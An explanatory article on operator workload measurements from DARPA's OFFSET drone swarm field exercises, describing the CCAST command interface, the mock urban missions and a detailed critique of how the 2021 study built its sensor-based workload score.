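# Measured operator workload in DARPA's OFFSET drone swarm field exercises

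## The OFFSET exercises and the swarm commander's job

OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) was a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology for the US military. It began in 2017 and held its last field exercise in November 2021. According to DARPA's *OFFSET* programme page, small infantry units would one day send swarms of 250 or more small aircraft and ground vehicles into cities. A swarm here is a large group of robots that coordinate partly among themselves, so a person can give an order to the group without steering each machine.

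Many military robots of the time needed a soldier each. Timothy Chung, the programme manager, wanted a single operator to direct the whole swarm. *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021) quotes him as saying, "I don't want 100-250 Soldiers or Marines running around with joysticks".

At the last exercise, two people took turns commanding one team's swarm while wearing sensors. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) published the results in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* ("heterogeneous" means that the swarm mixed several types of robot). They describe the results as the first human-performance data from real swarm deployments of this kind, and they answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes. How well the data support that answer depends a good deal on what the commander was doing and how much of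 the work software did.

### Two teams, six exercises

DARPA paid two contractors to build complete swarm systems. A team led by Raytheon BBN Technologies, with Oregon State University and the Minneapolis company SIFT, built the Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics system (CCAST). Northrop Grumman built the Rapid Integration Swarm Ecosystem (RISE), which was used for the same scenarios but had a different interface. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report that one user controlled 174 robots with RISE at the last exercise. Both people whose workload Adams and colleagues measured were on the CCAST team, which calls the person giving the orders the swarm commander. RISE calls that person the "swarm operator" and uses "commander" for a separate role.

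Smaller contractors, the "Swarm Sprinters", supplied parts for both systems. For example, *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) describes a tablet interface on which a user shaded an area of a map with a fingertip, and four rovers divided their time according to the shading.

When the programme opened, DARPA (2017) listed reconnaissance, finding ways in and out, and setting up a perimeter among the tactics it wanted. The field exercises (FX) put these into missions of growing size at Army training sites, which have streets and buildings but no inhabitants. *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*, a March 2021 briefing (Chung, 2021), gives a schedule of three missions with two exercises each. The table combines that schedule with the swarm sizes and final exercise dates from Adams and colleagues.

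| Exercise | Date | Site | Planned mission | Largest CCAST swarm reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FX-1 | 22–25 October 2018 | Camp Roberts, California | Isolate a building: about 2 city blocks, 50 robots | – |
| FX-2 | 5–13 June 2019 | Fort Benning, Georgia | As FX-1 | – |
| FX-3 | 7–19 December 2019 | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | Urban raid: about 4 blocks, 100 robots | 55 air, 30 ground |
| FX-4 | 1–12 August 2020 | Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | As FX-3 | 50 air, 60 ground |
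| FX-5 | January 2021 | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | Seize key terrain: about 8 blocks, 250 robots | Cancelled |
| FX-6 | 3–19 November 2021 | Fort Campbell, Kentucky and Tennessee | As FX-5 | 139 air, 44 ground, up to 100 virtual |

*Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) reports that the COVID-19 pandemic led to the cancellation of FX-5. FX-6 was also delayed; Chung's briefing still listed it for June and July 2021 at Joint Base Lewis-McChord. The teams therefore went fifteen months without a field exercise and then attempted the largest mission of the programme at a site they had not used before.

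DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) counts six field experiments, but only five of the six in Chung's schedule took place. The sixth in DARPA's count is probably a trial at the New York Fire Department's training site on Randall's Island. DARPA lists that site among the earlier locations, and it fits a preliminary exercise, FX-0, held before the numbered schedule began.

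The swarm sizes in the table are maximums. An exercise consisted of many shifts, the continuous sessions in which one person commanded the swarm, and the maximums for drones and rovers may have come from different shifts. Published totals for FX-6 also differ. Walker and colleagues report that one commander had up to 226 robots, which must include simulated vehicles because the maximums for CCAST's real ones add up to only 183. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reported that Raytheon's operator controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones. DARPA's figure of more than 300 combines the two teams' robots.

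Walker and colleagues caution that their figure of 226 counts connected robots, not all of which were necessarily busy. They prefer to count the robots that had a task at a given moment. An idle robot might be broken without the commander knowing it, or the commander might be saving it for later. By their count, commanders kept more robots at work at FX-6 than at FX-3 or FX-4, and they issued 147 tactics per shift, compared with 33 at FX-4. Walker and colleagues mainly credit a quicker menu and a better display of the mission plan, though FX-6 was also a longer event, with more time to refine procedures.

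### From an order to a robot

The CCAST commander at FX-6 wore a virtual reality headset and worked in a second-floor room of a cinder-block building. The commander couldn't see the robots or the mock town from there, but could hear the drones take off and return. The ground robots were not audible. CCAST's designers call this position "near the battle" because it is close enough for a fast data link but far enough back for the commander to wear a headset.

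The Immersive Interaction Interface (I3) showed the commander a model of the town, much like the sand tables on which officers once planned battles. SIFT, which made I3, combined elevation data and building outlines with a three-dimensional mesh made from photographs, often only a few days old. The commander used the left hand controller to turn, shrink or drag the town, and the right one to point at things and open menus. Robots appeared as small models, and those working on the same order appeared as one shaded group. A strip at the top showed how many vehicles of each type were available and whether their data were arriving. The commander could glance left to bring up the list of running orders, or right for the list of threats found so far.

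The robots are cheap commercial models. The drones range from about $750 to about $3,900, and the small rovers are priced in between. They communicate with the rest of the system over a private LTE network, the standard behind 4G mobile phones, and lose contact when a building is between them and the base station. Drone batteries last ten to twenty minutes. CCAST can add simulated vehicles to the real ones, and the commander gives orders to both in the same way.

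To survey the outside of a building, the commander issues a *tactic*, CCAST's word for a group behaviour that software turns into instructions for individual robots. Other tactics include forming a cordon, patrolling a route and exploring a building's interior. Surveying one building can take two clicks, one on the building and one to send the request. I3 uses defaults for the remaining settings, such as the allowed altitude range and the maximum number of robots.

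The request goes to the *dispatcher*, a central program that searches for unassigned robots that are near the building and have the right equipment and enough battery. In an example from Walker and colleagues, it assigns five drones. Four with forward-facing cameras scan the walls, and one with a downward-facing camera covers the roof. If there are no suitable robots or the request contains an error, the dispatcher returns a failure message, a synthetic voice announces "Surveil failed" and the symbol for the order changes on the sand table.

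Each drone then plans its own route. The planner builds a branching tree of possible paths from the robot's position and revises it as the robot moves. Drones climb above the rooftops and power lines, cross the town at that height and descend beside the building to scan the walls. Two robots that need the same airspace or stretch of road can block each other. A blocked robot first tries to resolve the conflict itself. If it stays stuck, the commander can send a "Nudge", which lifts a drone a set distance before it plans again, or can stop the robot and order it home. When a drone's battery runs low, another can automatically take over its part of the task. The symbol for the order changes as the work proceeds and disappears when the work is finished. The drones then fly back to the launch area, and the rovers wait where they are.

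Much of the early movement in a shift comes from a *mission plan* rather than individual orders. The plan is a sequence of tactics that team members write before the shift and, where possible, rehearse in a simulator. Once the robots are powered on in the launch area, the system assigns the available ones to the roles in the plan. The headset shows the plan as a tree above the sand table, with a red button under a raised cover at each point where the plan needs a human signal to continue. Pressing one button can send groups of drones to a whole district of the town. The plan usually has a separate button for each district so that the groups do not cross paths and collide on their way out and back.

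A mission plan therefore moves much of the thinking to the hours before the shift. Walker and colleagues compare the commander at this stage to a conductor who sets the timing and checks that the players follow the score. The number of robots in the air ten minutes after the start doesn't measure how many decisions the commander has just made.

For an order outside the plan, the commander can say which robots should carry it out in three ways:

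- **By name.** The commander picks each robot by its call sign.
- **By group label.** Every robot that carries the label accepts the order.
- **By "wildcard".** The commander leaves the choice to the dispatcher.

Naming particular robots is the most demanding option for the commander. It gives the greatest control, but Adams and colleagues note that it takes longer and that composing an order tends to raise workload, especially when the commander specifies vehicles. The interface helps a little by opening a short, partly filled-in menu when the commander points at a robot or a building, and simple commands such as "stop" or "return to launch" need no further detail.

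Commanders tried to use wildcards nearly always, and Walker and colleagues found that wildcards greatly increased how much a commander could get done in a mission. But the dispatcher software relied only on what the robots reported, so it treated a drone with an unreported fault as available. A commander who had watched that drone fail twice would pick a different one by hand. The swarms also mixed real and simulated vehicles, and some objectives required a real robot, so the commander had to make sure that the dispatcher had not filled the team with simulated ones. A robot could also accept a new order but not act on it until it had finished an older one of higher priority, which looked just like a failure to the commander.

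These problems piled up as a shift went on. The opening surveys ran largely by themselves, but Walker and colleagues report that later stages often "devolved" into tasking robots one at a time, occasionally waypoint by waypoint. By then faults had accumulated, and the remaining jobs, such as dealing with a threat in a doorway, required precision. In hindsight, they think they built the interface in the wrong order. They designed for high-level commands first, assuming the automation would work, and then had to add tools, exercise by exercise, for controlling single robots.

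In a single shift, the swarm commander sent five drones around a building with two clicks and also set a string of waypoints for one rover. Both tasks count as "commanding the swarm", which complicates any ratio of robots to people.

### The mock mission

To test all this without real enemies, DARPA covered its training sites with AprilTags, square printed patterns similar to QR codes. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid* (2020) describes tags on and inside buildings and around the streets at FX-3, representing items to investigate and hazards to avoid or make safe. A robot's camera reads the tag's number, and software looks up whether it stands for a civilian, a hostile fighter, a bomb, a coded message, a building number or a valuable target. Chung counted 811 different tags at FX-4. DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes a set-up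 with more than 1,000 tags and more than 100 electronic sensors spread over several city blocks. A few tags were electronic-paper screens, which the organisers could change during a scenario.

Tags made it much easier for the robots to recognize what they saw than it would be in a war. They also spared the commander some work. A tag identified a hostile fighter unambiguously, so nobody had to watch a video feed and judge whether a figure in a window was holding a rifle or a broom. The commander's workload, as measured at these exercises, therefore doesn't include that effort.

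DARPA paired some tags with Bluetooth beacons, short-range radio transmitters through which threats and robots could *neutralize* each other. Every CCAST robot carried a notional payload. An electronic payload could disable bombs and other devices, and an anti-personnel payload could "secure" a hostile fighter. Neutralizing some threats at FX-6 required several robots at the same time, with the right mix of payloads. A neutralized robot stopped its task. It could still move, but it could do nothing more for the mission until a simulated medic revived it. Neutralized rovers drove to the medic if the swarm had already found one, and drones flew back to the launch area and landed.

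I3 drew a ring around each known threat to show how far it could reach. The ring had a fixed radius, but walls and reflections unpredictably changed the Bluetooth signal's actual range. Walker and colleagues describe commanders puzzling over why an attack on a threat had not worked, or why a robot had dropped out at what looked like a safe distance. The test equipment caused this confusion, which would not exist in the same form in combat, although radio links and sensors there would cause other problems.

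The mission grew from one exercise to the next. At FX-2, the swarms had to find a mock city hall in a two-block area, isolate it, secure an object inside and then hold the building, in runs of up to 30 minutes, according to DARPA's *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019). At FX-3, they first gathered information, then isolated and secured whichever buildings the tags had indicated, often while separate groups of robots watched the surroundings. DARPA's *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020) describes a search for several items in a multistage scenario at FX-4. DARPA's staff gave the teams data after each run, and the teams changed their approach for the next.

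By FX-6 a CCAST mission typically had three phases. In the first, drones scanned the walls and roofs of buildings while rovers patrolled the streets, and the tags they read yielded clues. The commander then released the second phase, in which vehicles followed the clues to locate a high-value target. The third phase was to secure that target. Between phases, and often during them, the commander improvised, sending a few drones to a gap in the coverage or a rover into a building that looked promising.

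It rarely ran so smoothly. At FX-6, the threats neutralized many robots before they got far into the town. A person with a Bluetooth device had to walk through the launch area to revive the drones that had landed there, and for safety waited until many were down. Other team members changed batteries and watched the airspace. So the commander worked in bursts, launching a wave of robots, finding out which had survived, waiting for the ground crew and launching again.

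CCAST completed twenty shifts at FX-6, each lasting between one and three and a half hours. DARPA had originally planned for this mission to last four to six hours. On 16 November, the visitors' day, Steinquest watched a demonstration in which more than 100 robots mapped the site and looked for the target. Engineers from the teams were in command, and a DARPA contractor told Steinquest that the plan for a later Army trial was to train a soldier to take the engineer's place.

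### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited capacity. Researchers often treat it as purely mental effort. Adams and colleagues split it into five components, all of which turn up in the commander's job:

- **Cognitive:** working out which robots are stuck and what to do next.
- **Visual:** searching the sand table and reading its panels.
- **Auditory:** listening to alerts from the headset and to people in the room.
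- **Speech:** talking.
- **Physical:** moving the body, arms and fingers.

The speech component of workload reflects commanders' conversations with other people, mainly about safety and the data collection itself. SIFT originally intended commanders to speak their orders to the robots, but the team dropped the speech recognition software because it worked poorly in field conditions. Commanders also frequently ignored the audio alerts because so many people were talking to them.

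*Overload* is workload so high that performance tends to suffer, and *underload* is workload so low that it has the same effect. Underload is a familiar risk for anyone who watches automated equipment. Adams and colleagues express overall workload as a number from 0 to 100 and class 60 or more as overload, 25 or less as underload and everything between as normal. A commander who reaches 60 is not necessarily failing. Much depends on whether the tasks compete for the same resource. A person can listen to a colleague while looking at a map more easily than read two panels at once.

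Situation awareness, as distinct from workload, means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. If a drone stops moving on the sand table, the commander has to notice it among a hundred others and work out whether it has crashed, broken down or merely lost its connection. Walker and colleagues say their commanders made this judgement repeatedly from incomplete data. The commander also has to foresee whether the drone's survey will now leave one side of a building unseen. A commander who never noticed the drone would have less to think about, and might well score lower on workload.

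## How the 2021 study turned sensor readings into a workload score

Adams and colleagues measured workload at FX-6 in two ways. Sensors on and near the commander fed an algorithm that produced a score every five seconds, and about every ten minutes an experimenter asked the commander for spoken ratings. Their argument relies mostly on the sensor-based score, because it stayed in the normal range about 97% of the time. How much that figure means depends on how the algorithm works and how the researchers handled failed or missing sensors.

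### Two commanders and twelve shifts

Both commanders had helped develop CCAST and had been on the project since October 2017. By FX-6, each spent three to eight hours a week using I3, and both considered themselves very to highly proficient with it. Both were 31 to 40 years old and described themselves as good video game players. Commander 1 had commanded the swarm at every exercise, and Commander 2 only at FX-3 and FX-6.

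Adams and colleagues explain that a team member had to do the job because of the swarm's cost, the safety risks and the unfinished technology. Those reasons are fair, but using a team member limits the result to experts. A soldier with a few weeks of training would probably find the same shift harder, and two people are too few to show how much commanders differ.

The evaluation was also internal. Two of its three authors work for SIFT, which made the interface. The third, Julie Adams of Oregon State University, is another member of the CCAST team and has led work on the workload algorithm and the measurements behind it since 2008.

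The researchers began collecting data once the team had moved from integrating its systems to attempting the mission. They obtained sensor data from twelve of CCAST's twenty shifts, seven with Commander 1 and five with Commander 2. Four of the twelve took place in a hotel conference room on 11 November, when rain kept the team indoors and the whole swarm was virtual. The other eight took place at the Fort Campbell training site. In the last of these, the two commanders split the town and ran the swarm together, and the researchers recorded only Commander 1. That leaves seven shifts in which a single person commanded real robots.

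Adams and colleagues report a total of 22.5 hours of data, but their 12,181 usable estimates, at one every five seconds, cover just under 17 hours.

The study had no control condition, such as the same mission flown with ten robots, with a different interface or without a mission plan. The number of real robots at the site ranged from 27 to 140, but it changed with the weather, the state of the radio network and the aims of the day, not according to an experimental plan. The commanders mostly decided between themselves who would take which shift, although the experimenter discussed balancing the hours with them. Commander 2 had both the visitors' day and a shift in gusts of 28 miles an hour, so differences between the two commanders' scores could be due to the conditions they worked in.

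The experimenter sat at the same table as the commander, watched a live copy of the headset view, and passed messages between the commander and the rest of the team, who spoke by walkie-talkie. Some of the talking and listening that the sensors picked up was therefore with the experimenter.

### The sensors

Before each shift, the commander put on a chest strap under the clothes and a microphone headset. The strap, a BioPac Bioharness, recorded heart rate, breathing rate, posture and heart rate variability (the variation in time between beats). A badly placed strap gives implausibly low heart rates, of 50 or less, so the experimenter learned each commander's usual readings and checked the data before the shift began. The microphone captured the commander's speaking rate, volume and pitch. A decibel meter on the table measured the noise in the room.

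The team had never used these sensors outside a laboratory. The commander's room at FX-6 was often many degrees colder than the air outside, and the sensors were not built for such conditions. The table shows which readings the algorithm needs for each component of workload and which were available.

| Component | Readings the algorithm uses | Available at FX-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Heart rate, heart rate variability, noise | Heart data in all twelve shifts; most noise data substituted |
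| Physical | Heart rate, breathing rate, posture | All twelve shifts |
| Auditory | Noise | Real readings for part of five shifts |
| Speech | Speech rate, loudness, pitch, presence of a voice | Six of twelve shifts |
| Visual | Eye tracking | Never |

### From heartbeats to a score

Jamison Heard and Adams developed the algorithm, which reduces the last thirty seconds of each signal to four numbers. The *mean* gives the signal's level, and the *variance* gives its spread. The *slope* is the linear change over the whole thirty seconds, and the *average gradient* is the average of the changes from one second to the next. A heart rate holding steady at 90 and one climbing through 90 can have the same mean but different slopes. Adams and colleagues included the slope and average gradient partly because stress can raise a person's heart rate for a long time without any change in the work.

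The numbers then go into neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples how to turn inputs into an estimate. Each component has its own network, so a reading that matters for one component does not affect the estimates for the others. The cognitive, physical and auditory networks each produce an estimate every five seconds from thirty seconds of data, so consecutive estimates share twenty-five seconds of data. The 12,181 estimates are therefore far from independent, and a percentage of them is best read as a share of the time.

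Speech workload is estimated slightly differently, with a new value every second. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) describes an improved version of the speech network. This version examines five seconds of sound at a time and first checks for a human voice, using the sound's energy, its pitch and how often the sound wave crosses zero. If it finds no voice, it returns zero. Otherwise it passes seven measurements, including the number of syllables per second, to a network that gives a value between 0 and 4. Silently talking a problem through counts as cognitive workload rather than speech workload.

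The algorithm then adds the components with equal weight, but those with longer scales can contribute more to the total. *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020), the paper from which the FX-6 networks come, gives a range of 0 to 22 for cognitive workload, 0 to 12 for physical, and 0 to 4 each for auditory and speech. The overall range is 0 to 62, which leaves 20 for visual workload. Maximum cognitive workload therefore adds more than five times as much to the total as maximum speech workload.

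At FX-6 some components were missing, so Adams and colleagues filled them in and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (measured components + filled-in components) / 70.4

The score is the total as a percentage of 70.4, the highest total in a model of the laboratory task used to train the networks. A total of 30, for example, becomes a score of 42.6. The overload limit is a score of 60, or a total of about 42.2, and the underload limit is a score of 25, or a total of 17.6.

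Both limits come from Heard and Adams's earlier laboratory results. Adams and colleagues note that the upper limit matches the overload threshold of 60 in IMPRINT Pro, the software they used to model workload. IMPRINT Pro has no underload threshold. They do not say whether its 60 is a scaled score or a plain total. If it is a plain total, it equals a scaled score of 85 and does not match the upper limit. The laboratory figures below favour the lower limit.

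### What the networks learned to predict

A neural network that estimates workload must be trained on sensor readings labelled with the correct workload, and no instrument can supply those labels. Heard and Adams took theirs from IMPRINT Pro, software in which an analyst lists the tasks in a session, enters when each one starts and stops, and gives each a value for every workload component. A conversation, for instance, has a speech value of 4.0. The software adds up the values of all the tasks under way at each moment to produce a curve of predicted workload for the whole session.

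The analyst draws up this curve before any participant arrives and uses the same one for everyone. During training, the network learns which heart rates, voices and noise levels go with the parts of the session that the model rates as demanding. *Predicting task performance for intelligent human-machine interactions* (Heard, Baskaran and Adams, 2022) puts "ground-truth" in quotation marks when describing these labels, and *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (Giolando and Adams, 2025) calls them "pseudo ground truth labels".

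Workload depends on a person's capacity as well as on the tasks, but IMPRINT Pro models only the tasks. A participant who finds a task easy gets the same label as one who is struggling, so the network can learn about their differences only indirectly, if at all. This could make the estimates too high for two developers with four years of practice, who would have more spare capacity than the students in the laboratory.

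The laboratory task was a version of NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer simulation of supervising one remotely piloted aircraft. The participant has four jobs:

- **Tracking:** keeping a drifting circle on a cross-hair with a joystick.
- **System monitoring:** resetting two lights and four gauges when they go out of range.
- **Resource management:** keeping two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off.
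- **Communications:** changing radio frequencies on request and confirming each change aloud.

Heard and colleagues placed the jobs on separate monitors so that participants had to walk around a table to do them all. In the underload condition, tracking was automatic, one light or gauge a minute went out of range, no pumps failed and there were at most two radio requests a minute. In the overload condition, participants did the tracking by hand while twenty lights or gauges a minute went out of range, at least two pumps a minute failed and at least eight radio requests came in.

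### How the algorithm did in the laboratory

Heard (2019), in *An adaptive supervisory-based human-robot teaming architecture*, reports that the algorithm accurately estimated overall workload and every component in two evaluations, one with the human supervising the machine and one with human and robot working as peers. The *SAHRTA* paper, which mainly tested software that takes over some of a person's jobs when workload gets too high, gives figures for the walking version of the task. Ten of its eighteen participants worked without that help, in a 52.5-minute session that switched repeatedly among the three conditions.

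For these ten people, the average total was 9.8 in underload, 28.7 under normal load and 44.0 in overload. On the scale used at FX-6, those totals become about 14, 41 and 63, and each falls in the right band. The participants' own ratings also rose, from 8.6 to 14.1 to 18.7 on a scale from 6 to 30, while their performance score fell from 0.85 to 0.72 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect. This is decent evidence that the algorithm can distinguish quiet periods from busy ones, at least on average and for young people doing this task. Higher estimates also went with worse performance, but nobody could check this at FX-6 because that study has no performance score.

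The overload limit looks fairly strict. In the condition meant to overload participants, the total workload estimates averaged 44.0, only just above the limit of 42.2, with a standard deviation of 5.1. If the estimates followed a bell curve, roughly a third of them would have counted as normal.

In the laboratory, the algorithm also received *contextual features*, numbers taken from IMPRINT Pro that describe how much the person's current task draws on each component. The software inferred the current task from the last thing the participant had touched, so if they had moved the joystick, it assumed they were tracking. Heard and colleagues write that these features "were required for accurate workload estimates". At FX-6, Adams and colleagues set them all to zero because the commander's work had no fixed list of tasks with known values.

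The researchers describe zero as the appropriate setting for an unfamiliar environment. They acknowledge that task information has improved accuracy in the past, and Adams's group has been working on recognizing a person's current task from wearable sensors. They also agree that the job differs "quite a bit, especially in the number of vehicles" from the single-aircraft job used to train the networks they borrowed, but they had no closer match. The exercises changed too much from one shift to the next for anyone to write an IMPRINT Pro model of them in advance.

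### What replaced the missing readings

#### Visual workload

The researchers did not measure visual workload because the Valve Index headset has no eye tracker and their own tracker did not fit underneath it. The team discussed buying another headset but gave the idea a low priority. Instead, Adams and colleagues took the average visual value from the IMPRINT Pro model of the aircraft task and used it for every moment of every shift.

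The lack of a visual workload measurement matters because the commander's job consists largely of looking at things, and Adams and colleagues expect vision to be a main contributor to workload. They call substituting an average "a clear limitation", but argue that leaving visual workload out would have been worse because every score would then have been too low. They chose an average because a person is very unlikely to be at the maximum on every component at once, which they say their observation of the commanders confirmed.

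#### Speech

Speech data are missing for six of the twelve shifts. The equipment lacked a part on 11 November, the experimenter made an error on 12 November, and the system recorded only two minutes of sound in the final shift for unknown reasons. The researchers again filled the gaps with model averages. This distorts the overall score less because speech has a short scale, but a commander who says nothing for ten minutes is assigned speech workload in some shifts and not in others.

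#### Noise

The noise meter failed in every shift. A factory default setting made it stop recording, and neither resetting it nor trying to debug it during the exercise helped. It gave 35,562 good readings in five shifts, or 21.9% of the data points for those shifts, and none in the other seven.

Adams and colleagues kept the good readings and replaced each bad one with a random draw from a bell curve. The curve had the same mean as the good readings, 60.75 decibels (about the level of normal conversation), and the same standard deviation, 6 decibels. They cut off draws outside the recorded range of about 51 to 82 decibels. They argue that this method represents the sound of the exercise better than the alternatives, and it probably does for average loudness.

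But randomly drawn noise values can't reflect what is happening at the time. Real noise can stay high for a while, as when thirty drones take off outside the window over the course of a minute. Independent draws always vary around the same mean, so the loud and quiet values largely cancel out over a thirty-second window. In the final shift, for which every noise value was a random draw, the auditory estimate stayed between 50 and 59 out of 100 at all ten moments the study reports, whether the commander was busy or waiting. In the hotel conference room, the draws imitated the noise of a cinder-block building at Fort Campbell.

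The failure also affected the cognitive estimate, the largest component, which uses the variability of the noise level alongside the two heart measures. Noise is the only input to the cognitive network that does not come from the commander's body, and Adams and colleagues list it among their safeguards against mistaking stress for mental work. With random values replacing the noise readings, any variation in the cognitive estimate that is related to the commander must come from the heart data. Adams and colleagues conclude that stress inflated the physical estimate, which also depends on heart rate.

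### Why the score could hardly show underload

The lowest score in the study was 28.71, so by the study's own measure no commander was ever underloaded. This is slightly surprising, because the job involved long waits for batteries, medics and radio restarts. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the filled-in values have a larger effect when the measured workload is low, but they do not say how large.

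It is possible to work this out from the figures they publish. For the final shift, on the afternoon of 18 November, they give Commander 1's cognitive, auditory and physical estimates, each out of 100, together with the overall score at ten moments. One equation reproduces all ten scores to within 0.1 points:

score = 22.58 + 0.357 × cognitive + 0.096 × auditory + 0.202 × physical

The equation is an inference from those figures and does not appear in the study. It fits them so closely that it is very probably the calculation the researchers' software performed. The constant, 22.58, stays the same whatever the sensors record, so it must be the filled-in visual and speech workload. Those filled-in values alone equal about nine-tenths of the underload threshold of 25.

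At 14:20, according to the study, Commander 1 was "not actively doing anything" because the team was waiting for Commander 2 to launch the mission plan. The cognitive estimate was 12 out of 100, which contributed 4.4 points to the score. The physical estimate contributed 3.8 points, and the auditory estimate, which was based on random noise, contributed 5.7. The filled-in values added 22.6, bringing the score to 36.4, well within the normal range.

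In the final shift, even a commander with no cognitive or physical workload would have scored above the underload limit. The lowest of the ten auditory estimates adds 4.8 points to the constant, for a score of 27.4. In the other shifts, when the microphone worked, the constant was about 19.6 points, for visual workload alone. The auditory estimate added at least four more at the moments for which figures exist. That left little more than one point for thinking, speaking and moving combined before the score passed the limit, so an underload score was nearly impossible in those shifts too.

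Commander 1 may not have been underloaded at 14:20. The commander rated cognitive workload at 4 out of 7 at that moment, which suggests an anxious wait more than an idle one. Underload was more likely at 14:40, when the radio network had failed and the commanders could not reach the robots. Commander 1 then rated cognitive workload at 2 out of 7 and the algorithm estimated it at 13 out of 100, but the overall score was 33.6. The score would have been about 17 if visual and speech workload had been as low as in the laboratory's underload condition.

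A similar calculation with the laboratory data shows how much the score depends on vision. The *SAHRTA* paper gives averages for the total and for the four components that the sensors estimated. The table's last column adds the fixed visual value from FX-6, about 13.8 before scaling, to the sum of those four averages.

| Laboratory condition | Average total | Score on the FX-6 scale | Sum of the four sensor-based components | Score with the fixed visual value |
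|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underload | 9.8 | 14 | 5.6 | 28 |
| Normal load | 28.7 | 41 | 17.0 | 44 |
| Overload | 44.0 | 63 | 22.4 | 51 |

When visual workload is held constant, as it was in FX-6, the laboratory averages for all three conditions fall in the normal range, even though the researchers designed the underload and overload conditions to fall outside it. Visual workload accounted for about half of the difference between underload and overload in the laboratory.

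These are averages, and individual estimates vary around them, so the score could still reach overload at FX-6 despite the fixed value. It passed 60 a few hundred times, in some cases partly because of very high physical estimates. But the table suggests that the substitution hid some overload as well as any underload. In the laboratory's overload condition, visual workload was close to its ceiling of 20. If the same was true of a commander during a frantic few minutes at FX-6, the true score would have been up to nine points higher than the published one, enough to turn a published score of 52 into overload.

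The finding that commanders were in the normal range about 97% of the time is therefore much weaker than it sounds. Changes within a shift are more trustworthy, because a constant cannot make the score rise or fall. When the score climbs by fifteen points in two minutes, something in the sensor readings has changed, and Adams and colleagues can compare that change with the log of what the commander was doing. They rely heavily on this sensitivity to events when they defend the method. Their argument supports using the score to find the harder moments of a shift, but it does little to establish how hard those moments were.

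### Later work on the missing measurements

Laboratory work by Adams's group has since filled several of the gaps. Giolando and Adams equipped 64 participants with an eye tracker, a chest strap, a microphone, a noise meter, motion trackers and an armband for each arm. The group now estimates visual workload from pupil size, blink rate and timing, and how the gaze jumps and settles, a method it introduced in a 2023 paper.

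The estimate of physical workload has also changed. At FX-6 it was a single component based on heart rate, breathing and posture, which are poor measures of physical workload for someone who stands in one place and uses two hand controllers. The newer version separates large movements, fine movements and touch. It estimates fine movement from arm motion and the electrical activity of the forearm muscles, recorded by an armband. The commanders at FX-6 wore the same kind of armband, but the algorithm could not yet use the data. Adams and colleagues expect the new measures to be less affected by stress and fatigue.

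Giolando and Adams used these estimates to forecast workload, so that a system could intervene before a person became overloaded. With four minutes of history for all components, their forecasts one minute ahead had an average correlation of 0.70 with the IMPRINT Pro values for overall workload and 0.71 for visual workload, where 1 is a perfect match. They leave out results for speech and the three kinds of physical workload, either because the correlations were low or because the amount of history made too little difference. The paper therefore reports no forecast results for fine hand movement, which matters a great deal to someone commanding a swarm with two controllers.

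Participants in this newer study again supervised one simulated aircraft, and the labels again came from IMPRINT Pro. An eye tracker inside the headset would remove the largest constant from a future swarm study. The researchers would still need examples of underload and overload in a person commanding a hundred robots, which nobody has collected under controlled conditions.

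## What the sensor-based estimates showed

The twelve shifts produced 12,181 usable estimates, and the average overall workload score was 46.58 out of 100. Adams and colleagues classed 377 of the estimates as overload and the rest as normal load. None counted as underload, but the fixed visual value had made an underload score nearly impossible. Each estimate covered five seconds, so the commanders spent about 31 minutes of almost 17 hours in overload.

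The study reports that 3.19% of all usable estimates indicated overload (3.2% in its introduction), but this figure divides the 377 overload estimates by the 11,804 normal ones. As a share of all 12,181 estimates, overload accounts for 3.1%, a difference too small to affect the argument.

The half hour of overload came in pieces spread over eight of the twelve shifts. The table converts each shift's overload estimates into time.

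| Shift | Commander | Average score | Highest score | Time in overload | Share of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 (hotel) | 1 | 45.25 | 61.56 | 25 s | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 (hotel) | 1 | 51.88 | 67.19 | 6 min | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 16:30 (hotel) | 2 | 47.66 | 58.55 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 November, 18:00 (hotel) | 1 | 44.22 | 54.08 | 0 | 0% |
| 12 November, 08:30 | 2 | 48.68 | 64.61 | 2 min 55 s | 3.3% |
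| 13 November, 14:30 | 1 | 44.40 | 64.19 | 2 min 5 s | 2.2% |
| 14 November, 08:00 | 1 | 43.07 | 63.61 | 1 min | 0.5% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 2 | 50.48 | 70.23 | 10 min 35 s | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | 2 | 50.25 | 69.59 | 6 min 20 s | 6.1% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 1 | 41.73 | 54.63 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 2 | 48.42 | 63.57 | 2 min 5 s | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 13:30 (two commanders) | 1 | 42.20 | 58.36 | 0 | 0% |

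In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University podcast interview, Adams describes workload spikes that last three to five minutes and then subside. That range fits the longest spells of overload better than the typical ones. In five of the eight shifts with any overload, it totaled less than three minutes per shift. The study gives the lengths of four unbroken spells, all from 16 and 17 November: 30 seconds, 2 minutes 10 seconds, 3 minutes 35 seconds and 4 minutes 15 seconds.

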